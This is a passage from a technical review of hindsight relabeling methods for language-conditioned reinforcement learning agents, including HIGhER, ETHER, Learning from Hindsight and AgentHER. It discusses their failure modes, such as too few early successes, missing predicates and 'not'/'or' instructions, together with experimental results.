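Röder later concluded that HEIR had suffered from replaying too many expert labels. He limited relabeled transitions to a third of each training batch and ran a larger set of experiments, with three objects on the table and a different version of SAC. HEIR then did best on nearly all tasks, as one would expect of an oracle. Because he changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the limit, but they weaken the 2022 finding that learned labels are generally better than perfect ones. The *future* strategy still did best on the harder single tasks, while the three strategies were about equal on a mixture of reaching and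 pushing.

HIPSS still clearly beat HEIR at pushing objects of different sizes. In the two hardest mixtures of tasks, which added grasping and then lifting, it was the only method to make further progress, after 50 and 75 million steps. Röder again credits the noise in its labels. Corrupting HEIR's perfect labels would test this directly. Cideron and colleagues corrupted labels in a similar way in the grid room, where swapping half of the attributes made the agent worse.

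Röder also tested how well the generators label combinations they have never seen, this time from camera images. The instructions combined three colours with six verbs, three for reaching and three for pushing. When training paired the reaching verbs only with red and green, and the pushing verbs only with blue, HIPSS had trouble getting above 80 per cent accuracy on the missing pairs. A version built on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reached 95 per cent. When training instead included one colour for each verb, HIPSS was up to 10 points more accurate than the transformer version. A generator's accuracy on new instructions therefore depends on which combinations the agent has succeeded at, as well as on how many successes it has had.

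## Where the method fails, and what can replace each part

The fetch task suits HIGhER well because early successes are fairly common, only the final state matters, and the simulator can check any instruction. In other settings the method runs into five problems. Cideron and colleagues acknowledged that it needs early successes and cannot express "not" and "or". Denamganaï and colleagues added that its labels for states in the middle of an attempt are unreliable, that it needs a predicate, and that it assumes each state has only one correct instruction.

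### Too few early successes

The generator learns only from successes, and in the main experiment it started relabeling after 1,000 of them. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs about 1,000/*p* attempts to reach that number.

| Chance of success | Attempts for 1,000 successes | Steps, at up to 40 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 400,000,000 |

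The odds in the last row apply to an agent that needs four consecutive lucky picks, each with a one-in-ten chance. Collecting the successes could take such an agent 80 times as many steps as the whole main experiment. Until it has them, HIGhER is just DQN. The sign of this problem is a flat success rate while the set of training pairs barely grows. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the generator would still have almost nothing to learn from.

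HER doesn't have this problem, because its user supplies the mapping from states to instructions. As Cideron and colleagues point out, HER can work without any reward signal, while HIGhER only makes better use of the successes it gets. They suggest, but did not test, combining HIGhER with human demonstrations or with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. For realistic visual settings, they suggest training the generator in advance, which they also did not test. That may be the easiest option, since the generator needs only pictures of final states with matching sentences. A person could caption 1,000 pictures in a few days, although this brings back some of the human supervision that HIGhER was designed to avoid.

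### States in the middle of an attempt

The best version of HER takes substitute goals from several states of a trajectory. HIGhER can't safely do this because its generator was trained only on the final states of successful attempts. If the agent is walking past a red key at step 10, the generator will probably label that state "get a red key". A sign of this problem is a replay buffer full of instructions about objects that the agent saw but never touched.

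Reading only the final state is harmless in the fetch task but matters in longer tasks. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, the useful success happens partway through the episode, and the final state shows only a cup on the floor. HIPSS, the robot-arm method, avoids part of the problem by reading a sequence of states.

### The missing predicate

HIGhER learns the mapping from states to instructions, but not the predicate that checks whether a state satisfies an instruction. It can work without the predicate only by giving every relabeled attempt a fixed reward, even if the label is wrong.

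Denamganaï and colleagues tried to derive a predicate from the generator in a variant they call HIGhER+. It runs the generator on every state of a failed attempt and gives a reward wherever the generated sentence matches the one for the final state. After 200,000 steps on a BabyAI task in which the agent must pick up an object of a given colour and shape, HIGhER+ succeeded in 16.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 13.0 per cent for the baseline, a relative of DQN with a memory called R2D2.

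This is weak evidence, because each agent had only three runs, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.3 points, and lacked a feature that stabilizes R2D2's memory. The derived predicate also can't detect a wrong label, because it compares the final state's sentence with itself. Here, as in the fetch task, only the final state can merit a reward, so at best HIGhER+ behaves exactly like HIGhER with a fixed reward, and the test shows almost nothing about the predicate.

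In the same experiment, Denamganaï and colleagues tried to handle states in the middle of an attempt by training the generator to write an empty instruction for the last one, two or four states before a success. The agents succeeded in 15.0, 15.9 and 13.9 per cent of attempts respectively, no better than HIGhER+ without the extra training.

### Several true instructions for one state

An agent that picks up a blue ball has also satisfied the instructions "pick up a ball" and "pick up a blue object". HIGhER's generator outputs a single sentence, so the attempt enters the buffer as a success at only one of these instructions. If that instruction is usually the most specific one, the agent may learn to fetch a blue ball and still do badly when asked for any ball.

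In HIGhER+, differing descriptions of the same object also cause errors. Suppose the agent holds the same blue ball in two states, and the generator writes "a ball" for the first and "a blue ball" for the second. Both descriptions are true, but they don't match, so the first state gets no reward.

A simple remedy would be to sample several sentences from the generator, which already assigns a probability to every word, and store the attempt once with each sentence as its instruction. ACTRCE did something similar with its several teachers. But less probable sentences are more likely to be wrong.

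### "Not" and "or"

Cideron and colleagues state that HIGhER can't produce negative instructions, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or alternatives, such as "Pick the red ball or the blue key". A single final state doesn't contain enough information to generate them. A picture of an agent with a red ball fits "pick the red ball" and "pick the red ball or the blue key" equally well. If the environment gave instructions with "or", the generator would probably either leave out the second object or guess it.

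Cideron et al. propose giving the generator several successful trajectories for the same instruction together. If one ends with the red ball and another with the blue key, that is evidence for "or". If twenty trajectories all end with different objects and none is a red ball, "not the red ball" becomes a reasonable guess. They didn't test this, and it would make the shortage of early successes worse, because each instruction would need several successes instead of one.

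### ETHER: learning both functions from a guessing game

Denamganaï and colleagues designed ETHER (Emergent Textual Hindsight Experience Replay) to learn the mapping and the predicate without waiting for successes. It trains two extra networks, a speaker and a listener, on a guessing game:

1. The speaker receives one of the agent's observations and produces a message of up to ten symbols.
2. The listener receives the message and 65 candidate observations. It must pick the one the message describes, or report that it is absent.
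3. Training rewards both networks when the listener is right.

The speaker turns a state into a sentence, so it can serve as the mapping. The listener gives each pair of observation $s$ and message $g$ a score $z(s,g)$, and it also learns a threshold $\ell$ for "none of these". Applied to a single observation, this gives a predicate:

$$f(s,g)=1 \quad\text{if } z(s,g)\ge \ell, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

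The game uses every observation, so the speaker can learn before the agent has ever succeeded, and it can label states in the middle of an attempt.

The two networks develop their own language, which ETHER must link to the language of the instructions. To do this, it relies on the fact that an agent told to fetch a green key tends to see green things and keys along the way. Training pulls the representation of each word in the instruction towards what the agent saw during that attempt, and pushes other words away. This signal is noisy. When the instruction was to fetch a blue ball, BabyAI's expert agent saw boxes more often than any other type of object.

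After a million observations on the task with colours and shapes, the R2D2 baseline succeeded in 58.0 per cent of attempts, ETHER in 67.7 per cent and HER with oracle labels and an oracle predicate in 74.4 per cent. ETHER and the baseline each have a standard error of more than 4 points, so ETHER's lead could be due to chance. The comparison didn't include HIGhER. The baseline had plenty of successes without any relabeling, so the comparison also didn't test whether ETHER can learn without early successes.

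The language results are weaker still. The speaker mentioned at least one colour in view for 25 per cent of observations and at least one shape for 16 per cent. It scored zero on a stricter test that required the right colour and shape for the same object. If ETHER does help, it may be because it gives the agent extra rewarded practice at picking things up, as with the very noisy labels in the grid room.

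ETHER also doesn't solve the problem of several true instructions. Denamganaï and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained speaker and listener avoid two useless outcomes: a speaker that gives every state the same sentence, and a predicate that is always true. But their proof also implies that the speaker gives each state its own sentence, which the listener rejects for every other state. This suits a guessing game but not instructions, since "pick up the blue ball" has to be true in many different rooms. Real training doesn't fully reach this result, but it moves the speaker and listener toward it.

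### Learning from Hindsight: a pretrained model as the generator

A model already trained to describe images can recognize a red key without learning from the agent's successes. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use such a model to relabel robots' failed attempts. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They train it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes several attempts at the same instruction and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

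Learning from Hindsight steps in when a group's average reward is below 0.8:

1. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives the video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene.
2. The model answers "Nothing" if the gripper didn't visibly touch an object. Otherwise it writes one short instruction that describes what the robot did.
3. In a separate query, the model checks each attempt in the group against this instruction. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
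4. The policy trains on the group twice, under the original instruction and under the new one.

The "Nothing" option prevents invented goals for idle attempts, and the separate check can catch the method's wrong labels. Removing any one of "Nothing", "unsure" or the list of objects slowed learning.

DQN needs no correction for relabeled data, but GRPO does, because it learns from how likely the policy was to take each action. The exact correction multiplies the ratio between the action's probability under the new instruction and under the old one over all steps so far. Even a ratio of 0.94 at every step shrinks to 0.002 after 100 steps and to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 400. In practice, Xu and colleagues found a median product of 1.9 × 10⁻¹², which leaves almost nothing to learn from. They therefore use only the current step's ratio:

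$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid o_t,g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t,g)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image, $a_t$ the action, $g$ the original instruction and $g'$ the new one. This approximation ignores how the new instruction would have changed earlier steps, so it is biased but far more stable than the exact correction, which did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

On simulated tasks that differed from the policy's training tasks, Learning from Hindsight reached GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps instead of about 30, using about a fifth as many attempts. These results average four runs on each of four sets of ten tasks.

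The most direct test of the problem of missing early successes used the instruction "close the microwave", on which the policy started with a success rate of zero. Training with GRPO alone left the rate at zero. With relabeling, the robot learned from instructions such as "pull the microwave door open" and came to succeed in 94 per cent of attempts. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups, success fell back to zero. The instructions had to fit the behaviour in this test, whereas half-wrong labels did little harm in the grid room.

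On a real robot arm that had to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO. The experiment covered only one task, with one training run per method, and a person judged whether each attempt had carried out the original instruction.

Learning from Hindsight removes the need for early successes and can label events in the middle of an attempt. It replaces the predicate for new instructions with a fallible check, but still needs a reward for the original instructions. It keeps one instruction per group and prompts only for a description of what the robot did, so it doesn't address instructions containing "not" or "or", or attempts for which several instructions are true.

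It also needs a policy that already does something worth describing. On the real robot, training such a policy took 20 demonstrations for each of nine other tasks. In simulation, relabeling added about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 GPUs. The vision-language model also still produces false descriptions, such as one of a robot pouring a wine bottle's contents into a bowl.

For agents that follow directions through buildings, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) have such a model describe the whole path instead of the final state (*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*). This removes the limit to final states, but their method still needs demonstrations and expert corrections.

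### AgentHER: two language models that must agree

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels the failures of language-model agents that browse websites or call software tools. These agents leave a written record, so relabeling doesn't require vision. One language model summarizes what the agent achieved and writes a task that the record would fulfil. A second, from a different developer, checks the task against the record. Both must be confident enough, although a fallback in the pseudocode also accepts some tasks that only the first model approved. The agent's own model then trains on the relabeled records alongside real successes.

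Compared with training on successes alone, this raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. Human raters judged 97.1 and 96.0 per cent of the sampled labels valid. Processing 3,000 failed WebArena records cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes, and about 71 per cent of them yielded a usable label. Ding trained models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which are several generations old, so the gains may not carry over to current agents.

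Not all of the gain comes from accurate labels. For the smallest Qwen model in the main comparison, success on WebArena rose from 17.8 to 26.5 per cent. When random tasks replaced the fitting ones, success still reached 20.4 per cent. Another 2.5 points of the gain came from extra training on preferences between the new and the original task, which the comparison model didn't get.

One of Ding's examples shows how a bad label can pass both models. The agent had to list a software project's open issues that had *not* changed in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, of which 8 were recent, and wrongly concluded that none were old. The relabeling dropped the "not" and changed the task to listing all open issues. Both models accepted the new task, although the agent's final answer mentioned only 8.

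AgentHER can produce labels without early successes, uses results from any point in the record, and replaces the predicate with the two models' judgement. It still writes only one task per record, and it relies on failed attempts containing something useful. Unfinished attempts gave gains of 11 to 13 points, but attempts that failed because a tool crashed gave only about 2.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, which allows several goals per failed attempt. A language model writes a new plan for each goal, but the agent has not carried out these plans when the model writes them. In a test of 40 plans, the agent reached the goal with 34.
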